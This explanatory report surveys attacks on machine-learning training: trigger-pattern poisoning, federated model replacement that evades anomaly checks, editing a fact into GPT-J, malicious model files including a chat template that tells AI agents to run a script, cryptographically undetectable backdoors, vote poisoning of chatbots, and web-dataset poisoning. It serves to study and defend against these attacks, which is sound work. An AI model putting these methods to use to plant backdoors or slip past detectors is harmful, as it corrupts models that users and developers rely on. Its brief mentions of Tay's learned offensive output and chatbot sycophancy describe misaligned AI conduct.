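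Turner and colleagues therefore made the poisoned photos hard to classify before adding the trigger. Their more effective method changes the pixels slightly so that a separately trained network makes large errors on the photo, but a person still sees a bird. The other method uses an image generator to blend the photo partway towards another class. Turner and colleagues think blending worked less well because the results look blurry, so the model never has to rely on the trigger over strong evidence for another class.

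With the first method, poisoning 75 photos, or 1.5% of the chosen class and 0.15% of the training set, gave an attack success rate above 50% for half of the classes. Accuracy on clean photos did not visibly change, at 92% with data augmentation and 87% without. It fell only when all 5,000 photos of a class carried the trigger, because the model then relied entirely on the trigger and misclassified ordinary photos of that class. Turner and colleagues also measured the model's loss on the poisoned photos with the trigger removed. The loss stayed high throughout training because the model was classifying these photos almost entirely by the trigger.

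Reviewers would still notice a black-and-white pattern, and random cropping and flipping made a pattern in one corner almost useless, so the final version of the attack used a faint pattern in all four corners. It required poisoning about 300 photos, 0.6% of the training set. After training, the attacker no longer has to hide the pattern from reviewers and can use it at full contrast. Wherever the faint pattern worked more than 20% of the time, the full-contrast one worked essentially every time.

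This attacker knows the design of the victim's network and has data of the same kind. An attacker with a different network design and a different dataset did worse, but still did better than the version with unaltered photos. *Narcissus* (2022) reports a later attack that needs only typical examples of the chosen class, not the rest of the training data. The attack poisoned 0.05% of the training set.

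### Replacing the model in federated learning

In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages the results. Phone keyboards that learn to predict the next word are a typical use, because users' messages never leave their phones. In each round the server sends the current model G to a random subset of the n participants. Participant i trains it on local data and returns an updated model Lᵢ. The server then computes

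G_new = G + (r/n) · Σ (Lᵢ − G)

where r is the server's learning rate and the sum runs over the chosen participants.

One of them may be an attacker. Training on poisoned data and sending back the result achieves little, because the server shrinks every change by r/n, which is 1/100 in the experiments below, and mixes it with everyone else's. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, worked out what the attacker should send instead. The attacker first trains a model X that does the normal task well and also contains the backdoor. The aim is to make G_new equal to X, so the attacker puts X on the left of the equation and solves for their own submission L_a:

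L_a = G + (n/r) · (X − G) − Σ_others (Lᵢ − G)

The attacker can't see the other participants' changes. As the shared model nears the end of its training, however, those changes point in different directions and largely cancel out. The attacker drops the last term and submits G + (n/r)(X − G). The server's formula then gives

G_new = X + (r/n) · Σ_others (Lᵢ − G)

The factors n/r and r/n cancel, leaving X plus the small change that the other participants would have made anyway. For example, if a weight in G is 0.50, the attacker wants 0.53, and n/r is 100, the attacker submits 3.50. The server adds a hundredth of the 3.00 difference to 0.50, which gives 0.53.

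According to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an attacker who does not know n and r can raise the factor a little each round and watch how well the backdoor works. Factors below n/r also gave high success rates.

"How to Backdoor Federated Learning" tested the attack on CIFAR-10 photos split among 100 participants and on next-word prediction with 83,293 Reddit users as participants. The image backdoor made the model label cars with an unusual feature, such as a racing stripe, as birds. The text backdoor made the model suggest a word chosen by the attacker to end a particular sentence. These triggers occur in unaltered inputs, so the attacker doesn't have to modify any input once the model is in use.

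A single malicious submission in one round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on the normal task. Data poisoning by one participant in one round failed to introduce the backdoor. The backdoor from the malicious submission faded as other participants kept training, but even a poorly chosen text backdoor stayed effective for more than 20 rounds. Backdoors planted in the very early rounds tended to disappear quickly, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to last.

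An attacker who controls several participants gets more chances to plant the backdoor. On the photos, model replacement with 1% of participants was as effective as poisoning the data of 20%. On the text, model replacement with 8 participants (0.01%) was enough for a 50% success rate. Data poisoning would need 400 participants according to the paper's introduction, or 2.5% (about 2,000) according to its results, which is 50 to 250 times as many.

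The image results come from a narrow test. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three photos, and arranged the data so that no honest participant had pictures with the trigger feature. The backdoor fades from the shared model faster when honest participants have similar pictures.

Researchers also disagree about how realistic the attack is. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic in practice, because it assumes a stronger attacker than gradual poisoning over many rounds does. A submission scaled up 100 times would also stand out if the server inspected it, but many designs use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined update, because individual updates leak information about people's data. To evade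 servers that can inspect individual updates, Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained X with an extra penalty for appearing unusual, which got it past several kinds of anomaly check.

### Editing one fact inside a published model

Anyone can download an open model, change it and publish the result. In 2023 Huynh and Hardouin, two employees of the company Mithril Security, did this to GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI. *PoisonGPT* describes how they changed one fact, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon.

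They used a published editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one matrix W in one layer. Let k be the list of numbers that the layer receives when the text mentions the first man on the moon, and u the output that would lead to "Yuri Gagarin". In simplified form, the edited matrix is

W′ = W + (u − Wk) · kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly u. For any input q at right angles to k, kᵀq is zero, so W′q equals Wq and the layer behaves as before. Real inputs are rarely at exact right angles, so the full method also uses statistics from ordinary text to limit side effects. The edit needs no training data. It is closer to a targeted attack than to a backdoor, since anyone who asks about the first moon landing gets the false answer.

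Huynh and Hardouin tested the original and edited models on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, and found that accuracy differed by 0.1%. This is weak evidence that benchmarks miss such edits, because ToxiGen does not test knowledge of space history. It does show that the edit left an unrelated ability intact, so a site that screened uploads with a general benchmark would probably accept the model.

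They uploaded it to Hugging Face, the most widely used site for sharing models, under EleutherAI's account name with one letter missing. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the page said that it wasn't the real EleutherAI and was only for research, but it didn't say that the model gave false information. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril Security publicly described the model as malicious. Mithril Security had a commercial interest in the demonstration because it was developing a product to certify where models come from.

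Today an attacker could tamper with just a LoRA adapter, a small file of changes to a language model's weight matrices that many developers use to customise the model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) notes that Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of adapters, which users often install after a quick check at most, and shows that poisoned training data can reliably plant backdoors in them. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) covers an attacker who has no training data, but who takes a published adapter, builds a version with the same function plus a backdoor, and publishes that version.

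### Model files that run code

A downloaded model file can also contain an attack that doesn't depend on anything the model learned. Many models come in pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call functions that run system commands. Loading a malicious pickle file therefore runs the attacker's code, whether or not the model inside works.

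Malicious code in a model file is a software attack and needs different defences from a backdoor in the weights. The code acts on the computer, for example by opening a network connection, so security tools can look for it. A backdoor in the weights acts only through the model's answers. Newer formats such as SafeTensors store only numbers, which prevents code from running during loading but doesn't stop a backdoor, because the backdoor is itself made of numbers.

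Most documented cases of malicious models on public hubs involve conventional malicious code. In early 2025, the news site heise online reported in *Hugging Face: Malicious ML models uncovered on development platform* on pickle-based models that gave attackers remote control of the victim's machine. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer described a fake copy of an OpenAI release in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository*. The copy had over 200,000 downloads, and its loader script installed software that steals information from Windows computers.

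Larger scans suggest that such uploads are rare. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, ran models from three hubs in isolation and watched for harmful system activity. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes a similar test on models from Hugging Face. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, searched for tampering in GGUF files, which people use to run language models on their own computers.

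| Scan | Scope | Malicious models found |
|---|---|---|
| Ali and Case, uploads from March to May 2026 | 145,000 models on three hubs | 41, all on Hugging Face |
| Ali and Case, continued to August 2026 | 224,164 more models on Hugging Face | 105 |
| *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* | 77,974 PyTorch and Keras models | 23 |
| Düzgün, November 2026 | all 3.27 million public Hugging Face repositories | 5 GGUF models |

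The first three rows give rates between one model in 2,000 and one in 3,600. Ali and Case identify only two of their first 41 as real-world malware. Their count is also too low, since other scanners found eight malicious models in a sample of 10,000 and Ali and Case's tool caught five of those. The other scanners detected between 29% and 93% of the 41.

The software that loads a model can also have flaws, so avoiding pickle doesn't remove all the risk. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, a July 2026 article in Infosecurity Magazine, reported flaws in a popular image-generation library that let a model's repository run code despite a check meant to prevent it. Hugging Face had fixed the flaws in May.

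Düzgün's five models, which had 2,428 downloads between them, fall between a software attack and a backdoor. The attackers didn't change the weights. They changed the chat template, a small program in the file that assembles the text the model reads. In some of the models, when the user's message contains a trigger phrase, the template inserts a hidden instruction telling AI agents to download and run a script. This looks like a backdoor to the user, but replacing the template removes it.

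None of these scans checks for behaviour stored in the weights, so they can't show how many published models contain backdoors. Openly altered models are common. The journalist Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 on the site in July that were labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Unlike the makers of these models, someone planting a backdoor would hide the change.

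### Backdoors that nobody can feasibly detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some models, no scanner can detect a backdoor in the weights if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Better scanners might still find backdoors in the weights of other models.

Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it take any application, change a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount, and get the loan approved. It could sell this as a service.

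Formally, such a backdoor consists of two algorithms. The first trains a classifier and produces the key. The second takes any input x and the key, and returns a nearby input x′ to which the classifier gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell this classifier from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. Goldwasser and colleagues use "black-box" and "white-box" to describe what the detector can see, whereas most work on poisoning uses them to describe what the attacker knows.

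**The black-box result covers every kind of classifier.** It requires only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The attack uses digital signatures, in which the holder of a secret key can sign a message and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The attacker adds a signature checker to the finished classifier. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier's answer. Otherwise, the classifier works as usual. To activate the backdoor, the attacker replaces the signature part of an input with a valid signature for the message part.

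Without the key, finding an input that triggers the backdoor would require forging a signature. A customer who can only send queries therefore never sees any difference from the original classifier. Even a customer who reads the whole program can't find a triggering input, and seeing other people's triggering inputs doesn't help to make new ones. But someone reading the program could notice that it contains a signature checker, which the construction doesn't hide.

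**The white-box result hides the backdoor from someone who reads every parameter, but it covers far fewer models.** The main case is a network that learns from random Fourier features:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

An honest trainer draws each gᵢ from a normal distribution and trains only the output weights wᵢ. The attacker draws each gᵢ from a different distribution, chosen so that its product with a secret key s is always close to a whole number plus a half. Adding s to the input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which flips the sign of each cosine and therefore of the sum and the answer.

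Telling the two distributions apart is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which are also the basis of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. If those problems are hard, no efficient test on the parameters and training data can find the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues outline a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron. This construction instead assumes that finding a hidden cluster in a random graph is hard.

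The attacker in the white-box result uses the customer's own data and the agreed training algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers. A customer who demanded proof that the company had run the right algorithm on the right data would still receive a backdoored model, unless the proof covered the random numbers too. Unlike in the signature version, anyone who sees one input before and after it is triggered can recover the key s by subtracting the original from the triggered input, because every triggered input is the original plus s.

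Both white-box constructions leave the random first layer untrained, whereas modern networks train all their layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. But they prove that any network can be rebuilt with one extra layer so that it computes the same function and gradient descent never changes it. A developer who tried to fine-tune such a network would see no change, which ought to arouse suspicion.

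The theorems also concern a dishonest trainer, who has much more control than someone who only contributes data. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors made by data poisoning are probably detectable, because known statistical tests pick up the traces they leave.

Inspecting a language model's weights can reveal a backdoor whose maker didn't try to hide it. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, separated clean from poisoned adapters with 100% accuracy on their own test set without running the models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that an auditor can often read part of the trigger from the weights, where it ranks first among tens of thousands of word fragments. It also reports that an attacker who knows about the test can suppress this signal during training without weakening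 the backdoor.

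## Model skewing through manipulated feedback data

An attacker may need only a set of user accounts to skew a model that is already in use, while planting a backdoor in a published model takes some skill at training or editing models. Besides spam filters, the models at risk include shops' recommenders, which learn from ratings, and lenders' risk models, which learn from records of earlier loans. The service's own software copies this data into the training set, so a security team looking for a break-in won't find one.

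### Unblocking a sender in four weeks

Suppose an email provider keeps a spam estimate between 0 and 1 for every sender and blocks a sender while its estimate is at least 0.60. Once a week the provider blends in the latest reports:

new estimate = 0.7 · old estimate + 0.3 · share of the week's reports that say "spam"

Customers send 1,000 reports a week about one sender, and 80% of them mark it as spam, so the estimate for that sender stays at 0.80. The sender then starts adding 600 "not spam" reports a week from fake accounts. Now only 800 of the 1,600 weekly reports, or 50%, mark it as spam. The estimate falls from 0.80 to 0.71, 0.647, 0.603 and 0.572 over four weeks, and blocking ends in the fourth.

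The provider has an alarm for weekly changes above 0.10, but it never goes off because the largest change is 0.09. That change comes in the first week, since the estimate moves 30% of the remaining distance to 0.50 each week. A sender who guesses the alarm's threshold can keep each weekly change below it.

| Fake reports a week | Blocking ends in | Fake reports in total | Largest weekly change |
|---|---|---|---|
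| 400 | week 6 | 2,400 | 0.07 |
| 600 | week 4 | 2,400 | 0.09 |
| 714 | week 3 | 2,142 | just under 0.10 |
| 5,001 | week 1 | 5,001 | 0.20, so the alarm sounds |

With 333 fake reports a week or fewer, the attack never works, because at least 60% of the reports are still marked as spam. Blending in only 30% of new data means that a one-week attack requires many fake reports and is easy to notice, but it does little against an attacker who spreads the attack over many weeks.

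The effect also wears off, so the sender has to keep submitting fake reports for as long as it wants its mail delivered. If the fake reports stop after week four, one week of genuine reports raises the estimate from 0.572 to 0.640 and the block returns.

The example assumes that customers keep sending 1,000 reports a week about a sender whose mail now goes to spam. Few people read their spam folder, so genuine reports would probably fall, and the attacker would need proportionally fewer fake ones. With 100 genuine reports a week, 60 fake ones give the same four estimates.

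### Gmail, store ratings and Tay

Elie Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to throw Gmail's filter off. He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. The NIST taxonomy dates the Gmail campaigns it describes to around the time of Tay, more than a year earlier, so these may be different attacks.

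Bursztein's account is good evidence that spammers try this, but he gave no figures for the reports and didn't say whether any attempt got spam delivered. Gmail combined several classifiers with a reputation system, so shifting one classifier would not necessarily have let the mail through.

Attackers also use feedback to get legitimate content punished, which Bursztein calls feedback weaponization. In 2017, a group of users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings on CNN's app to lower its ranking in Google's and Apple's app stores. Bursztein also described attackers giving fake likes to innocent people's content, either to cover their tracks or to get those people penalised. A provider that punishes whoever benefits from fake feedback may therefore punish innocent people.

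Recommender systems are vulnerable to fake feedback because they learn from which items the same people like. Suppose a shop's page for each product recommends the other product that the largest number of its fans also like. A popular kettle has 2,000 fans, and the page recommends a toaster that 300 of them also like. A rival toaster maker would need 301 fake accounts that like both the kettle and its own toaster to replace that recommendation. For a teapot with 40 fans, 6 of whom like the recommended product, seven fake accounts would be enough. Real recommenders use more elaborate models, but they learn from the same overlaps, so obscure items are likely to be the easiest to manipulate. Counting ratings only from people who bought the product would make fake ratings more expensive.

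The best-known case of users corrupting a live system is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016. According to MITRE, a US nonprofit that keeps the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, Tay used its conversations as training data, and users coordinated to fill them with racist and offensive language. They used a "repeat after me" command that made the bot repeat anything. MITRE writes that Tay then produced such language unprompted in conversations with other people. An article in the AI Incident Database traces the coordination to a 4chan post a few hours after the launch. Microsoft suspended the account and apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016).

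It is unclear how much of this was skewing. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, many of the nastiest of Tay's more than 96,000 tweets were copies of what users had told it to repeat. Repeating a sentence on command doesn't change a model's parameters, so only the unprompted tweets are evidence that Tay had learned from the attackers. MITRE doesn't give a count of those.

### What OWASP's loan scenario has to mean

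OWASP (2023) illustrates model skewing with a financial institution whose model predicts the creditworthiness of loan applicants. An attacker who wants a loan feeds the system fake feedback in which high-risk applicants had been approved, and the institution retrains the model on it. OWASP concludes that the model's predictions are "skewed towards low-risk applicants" and that the attacker's chances of getting a loan rise significantly.

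The scenario's conclusion doesn't follow if it is read literally. A model that favoured low-risk applicants more strongly would be more likely to reject a high-risk attacker, and a low-risk attacker would hardly need the attack. The scenario works only if the retrained model rates applicants like the attacker as low-risk. Its wording confuses predicting "low risk" more often with favouring low-risk applicants.

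The fake feedback must also match what the model learns to predict. False approvals work if the lender trains its model to copy past decisions. But a model of creditworthiness normally learns from whether borrowers repaid, which an approval record doesn't show. Suppose the lender approves anyone with an estimated repayment chance of at least 80%, and 60 of 100 past borrowers with the attacker's profile repaid. Adding 100 false approvals with no repayment result leaves the estimate at 60%. Adding 100 false records of repaid loans raises it to 160 out of 200, or 80%, and the attacker gets the loan.

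Loan repayment records would be hard for an outsider to fake. Anyone can press "not spam", but repayment records come from the lender's own accounts, so the attacker would need an insider, a break-in or a poorly protected connection to the system that stores them. A gang could also take out small loans under many identities and repay them, creating true records that mislead the model, but this would take money and time and isn't part of the scenario.

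A false good rating tends to correct itself as the lender loses money on defaults. If the next 100 borrowers with the attacker's profile get loans and 60 repay, the estimated repayment rate falls to 220 out of 300, or 73%, and the lender stops approving them. This correction can be slow, because defaults can take months or years to show up.

A false bad rating can last much longer. If an attacker planted fake defaults to make the lender reject a group of people, those people would never get loans and so could never prove the model wrong. Researchers face the same problem with untampered data. According to an article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, Blattner and Nelson had to use rejected mortgage applicants' repayment of other debts, such as car loans, to infer whether they would have defaulted on a mortgage. *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans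 Risk Prediction* (2025) found that a loan model's precision can appear to improve over time while its survival bias grows. Survival bias comes from learning only from the people who passed earlier rounds of selection. A lender that tracked only precision could miss a group it had wrongly rejected.

### Votes on a chatbot's answers

Chatbot companies tune their models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from the public, as well as judgements from paid raters. Public votes seemed low-risk for three reasons. Millions of other votes would dilute any one person's, tuning on preferences was thought to change a model's tone more than its knowledge, and users can't write the answers they vote on. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested all three assumptions.

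Their attacker is an ordinary user who chooses prompts and votes. The trick is to ask in a way that makes the model give a false answer about half the time, then upvote the false answers and downvote the true ones. A simplified calculation shows why half is best. Let p be the probability that the model gives the false answer. The attacker can upvote that answer only when it appears, which happens a share p of the time. Each upvote then has an effect proportional to 1 − p, because training has little left to change once an answer is nearly certain. The average effect per prompt is proportional to

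p · (1 − p)

which is largest at p = 1/2. At p = 1% it is about 25 times smaller.

Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open language model, on 2,000 pieces of feedback, 200 of them from an attacker. The attacker promoted a made-up animal, fake financial news or an insecure way of writing code. They tested the model first by having it choose between a true and a false option, or a secure and an insecure one, and then with open-ended questions.

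| What the attacker promoted | Chosen before the attack | Chosen after the attack | Appeared in open answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up animal | 5% | 51–65% | no effect |
| Fake financial news | 34% | 81% | no effect |
| Insecure code | not reported | 53% | 60% |

A model that guessed would score 50% on these two-option questions, so the lower figure for the made-up animal means that the attack moved the model from rejecting the claim to choosing at chance. The 65% came from prompts that also included the question later used to test the model. An attacker who could write training examples directly reached 97% on the two-option questions and 93% on open ones, so being limited to votes makes the attack much less effective.

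Open-ended answers matter more in practice. The attack had no effect on the facts in those answers with up to 5,000 pieces of feedback, even when 40% came from the attacker. In a preliminary run with 10,000 pieces, half of them poisoned, 16% of the answers were false. The attack promoted insecure code much more easily. Hillel and colleagues suggest that shifting a model between two behaviors it already has is easier than overriding facts it has learned. The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed about the same throughout.

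Dilution did not help much on the two-option questions. With 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the fake news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues conclude that success depends mainly on the absolute number of poisoned votes. They suggest this is because the poisoned votes all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary votes concern other subjects and don't offset them. In the weekly filter example, the genuine reports are about the same sender as the fake ones and do offset them, so the attacker's share of reports decides the outcome. The attacker's share of feedback on one subject, which is 100% for a made-up animal, is probably a better guide than the share of all feedback.

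The paper overstates some of its results. Hillel and colleagues call the attack comparable under DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, but with DPO the model picked the false option only 11% of the time, against 51–65% under their main method, KTO, which trains on single votes. They also tried their prompts on GPT-5, which gave the planted answer 43% of the time. This shows only that a stronger model can follow the prompts, because they didn't train GPT-5 on votes. Commercial providers may also have safeguards that the experiments did not include.

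Researchers have since moved towards models that learn from conversations without any votes. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a method that improved a model by training it on raw conversations with real users, even when some replies were noisy or irrelevant. According to the paper, the method does not by itself distinguish harmless signals from adversarial ones.

*Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026) shows that a user can poison models that keep updating their parameters during a chat session by sending ordinary messages. The attack succeeded more often with updates on than in matching sessions with updates off. Most of that increase disappeared when the model learned from unrelated or harmless text instead, while still answering the attacker's messages, which suggests that learning from those messages caused it. A check on users' inputs flagged every attack before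 its final request. An existing detector based on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, missed every successful attack on the model Qwen3-8B.

### Drift and training-serving skew

The weekly filter's estimate could also fall to 0.71, 0.647, 0.603 and 0.572 without an attacker. This would happen if the sender cleaned up its mailing list and the share of customers' reports saying spam fell from 80% to 50%, and unblocking the sender would then be the right decision. Engineers call such a change in the world drift, and a model is supposed to follow it. Because the estimate is the same in both cases, the provider has to look at who is reporting and how many reports there are. In the attack, the number of reports jumped by 60% in the first week, while under drift it would not have to change.

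Honest feedback can also push a model the wrong way. Hillel and colleagues describe sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, as a known risk of learning from users, citing a 2025 disclosure by OpenAI. It is also hard to tell an attack on a chatbot from a change in people's tastes. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) cites a method called CAPTURE that makes this distinction for the stored memories of AI agents, but not for learning that changes a model's parameters.

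Training-serving skew is an engineering fault in which the software that prepares training data computes something differently from the software in the live service. It involves neither an attacker nor a change in the world. Suppose the training software counts links in a whole email, while the live filter reads only the first few paragraphs to save time. If an email has twelve links at the bottom, the training software counts twelve and the live filter counts none, so the filter misjudges the email even though every label was correct. Engineers can find the fault by running the same emails through both programs and comparing the results. After a skewing attack, the two programs agree, and the fault is in the labels. Retraining doesn't fix training-serving skew, because the mismatch remains.

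### Controls and what gets past them

Among other controls, OWASP recommends using digital signatures and checksums to verify that feedback is genuine. These can confirm which account sent a report and that nobody altered it on the way, which would stop an intruder from inserting loan records, but they cannot show whether the sender was honest. In the chatbot experiments, every vote came from a valid user, and a spammer can email its own accounts and then report the messages as "not spam".

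Limits per account make the attack more expensive. Bursztein recommends capping how many examples each user can contribute, or giving each additional report from the same user less weight. Suppose a user's second report counts for half, the third for one-third, and so on. If the 600 fake reports came from six accounts, they would count as only about 31, and the estimate would fall from 0.80 to 0.793 in the first week. Six hundred accounts sending one report each would get past this control entirely. Bursztein notes that the wide use of such limits is a major reason for the busy black market in accounts. The limits would still have forced the attacker in the chatbot experiments, who cast 200 votes, to obtain many more accounts.

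A frozen reference set is a fixed collection of known spam and legitimate mail that every new version of the filter must classify correctly before it goes live. Bursztein calls it a golden dataset. Attackers can't change its labels by voting, but a skewed filter still passes if the set has no mail from the attacker's sender. General tests have the same gap, as the steady knowledge scores in the chatbot experiments show. Because spam changes, the provider also has to refresh the set with recent mail, whose labels may come from the same users whose feedback trains the filter.

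In staged retraining, the provider runs the new model alongside the old one before switching over and compares their answers on the same traffic. Bursztein also suggests testing the new model on a small share of users or on past data. These checks catch sudden changes, but each week's model in the filter example differs only slightly from the last, so the provider should also compare it with a much older version. An alarm for a change of more than 0.10 from the original estimate of 0.80 would have gone off in week two, when the estimate was 0.647, two weeks before the block ended. It would also go off for a sender that had really improved, so someone would have to investigate, and a large provider has too many senders to check by hand.

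Patterns in the feedback can help identify which cases to check. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests looking for unusual submission rates, reports that arrive at fixed intervals, and sudden changes from a baseline, such as a 400% rise in five-star ratings from a single region. An attacker can avoid these signals by spreading reports over many regions and varying their timing, and a new product has no baseline yet.

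A provider could also use another model to judge each claim before training on it. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* tests such a gate against a fixed attacker and against one that adapts by screening its lies first. However, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) finds that judge models often miss the faults that users notice in answers, so a provider that kept only the feedback its judge agreed with would lose many of the users' corrections.

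OWASP's AI Exchange adds that continuous retraining moves training data into the live system, where it needs the same protection as in development. It recommends restricting access to feedback datasets and keeping earlier versions of them. Restricting access keeps intruders out but doesn't stop users from sending fake reports, since they are supposed to send feedback. Earlier versions let a provider retrain without the fake reports if it can identify them.

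## Getting poisoned content into data collected from the web

A spammer who wants to skew a mail filter only needs an account with the provider. Poisoning a model trained on web data is harder to start, because outsiders can't easily tell which pages the developer will collect. Most research on poisoning assumed the attacker could already change the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways for an attacker with little money and no inside help to get planted content into a dataset.

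### Buying the addresses that a dataset points to

Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses rather than as the images themselves. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion addresses with a caption for each. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and republishing them would raise privacy and copyright problems, so users download them from the original sites. The list stays fixed, but whoever controls a site can change what it serves. In split-view poisoning, an attacker uses this to give people who download the dataset something different from what its makers saw.

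The cheapest way to take control of an image is to buy the domain that hosts it. When an owner lets a domain lapse, anyone can register it and serve new images at the old addresses. Every later download of the dataset gets the new images, so the attacker doesn't have to guess when people will download it. The attacker can't change the captions, because they are part of the list, but can pick domains whose captions suit the attack.

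Carlini and colleagues measured how much of each dataset was hosted on expired domains and how much of that an attacker could buy for $1,000. The last column of the table below shows which datasets include hashes, the main fix they proposed.

| Dataset | Released | On lapsed domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Hashes of the content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% | yes, but most download scripts ignore them |
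| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% | yes, but most download scripts ignore them |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | 0.17% | no |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | added after the warning |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | 0.12% | added after the warning |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | added after the warning |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% | added after the warning |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | only a weaker kind |
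| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 0.24% | 0.02% | no |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 0.09% | 0.01% | no |

An attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, by buying domains for no more than $60 a year. Older datasets are generally more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are vulnerable too. Because COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, an attacker could already have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images for under $1,000 on the day it came out.

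The attack affects only people who download the dataset after the attacker buys the domains. To find out how many do, the team bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

They also simulated an attack by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the data, in their own copy of LAION-400M and using it to train a model that matches images to text. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen image 60% of the time. A second version, designed to get a harmless image flagged as sexually explicit, succeeded more than 90% of the time. So the fixed captions don't protect the dataset, although these figures come from a single round of training.

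Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used this attack. They searched for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. In Conceptual Captions 3M they found one such domain, which belonged to a speculator serving advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but about three-quarters of its domains had at least one altered image, and the team could inspect only a few thousand of them.

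### Editing a page just before the snapshot

An attacker can't poison Wikipedia by buying domains, but can use frontrunning poisoning, which means timing a false edit to land just before the site is copied. Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site and instead publishes a full copy, or snapshot, twice a month. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but a false edit that is on the page when it is copied stays in that snapshot permanently.

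The snapshot process is regular enough that Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when it would reach an article. They made no edits and worked from Wikipedia's public records of past snapshots and reversals. About 32% of reversals took more than an hour. With conservative assumptions about their timing errors, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia.

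That figure is the share of malicious edits that would survive until the snapshot if the attacker edited every article once, and Wikipedia would block anyone who tried. An attacker targeting a single article would have about one chance in 15 of getting an edit into the snapshot on each attempt, and could try again.

The estimate was higher for 22 of the 35 other language editions tested, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict. Datasets in other languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

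### Hashes, delays and what they cost

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the fingerprint. If a dataset lists each image's hash along with its address, the download software can discard every image that doesn't match. The maintainers of six datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. These were the four datasets marked in the table and the two other parts of LAION-5B. The team also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they logged. The three datasets released after the paper first appeared, Falcon RefinedWeb, OBELISC and MMC4-FF, still had no hashes.

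Checking hashes also discards a lot of good data, because site owners resize and recompress their images. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would have discarded 62% of the available images. A perceptual hash, which stays nearly the same when someone resizes an image, would keep more of them. COYO-700M uses perceptual hashes, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that passes the check.

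A dataset can avoid this problem by storing the images themselves instead of links to them. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes an image dataset that does this because other people can change what open-web links lead to. Copyright keeps many other datasets from storing their images, but all the images in this one are in the public domain.

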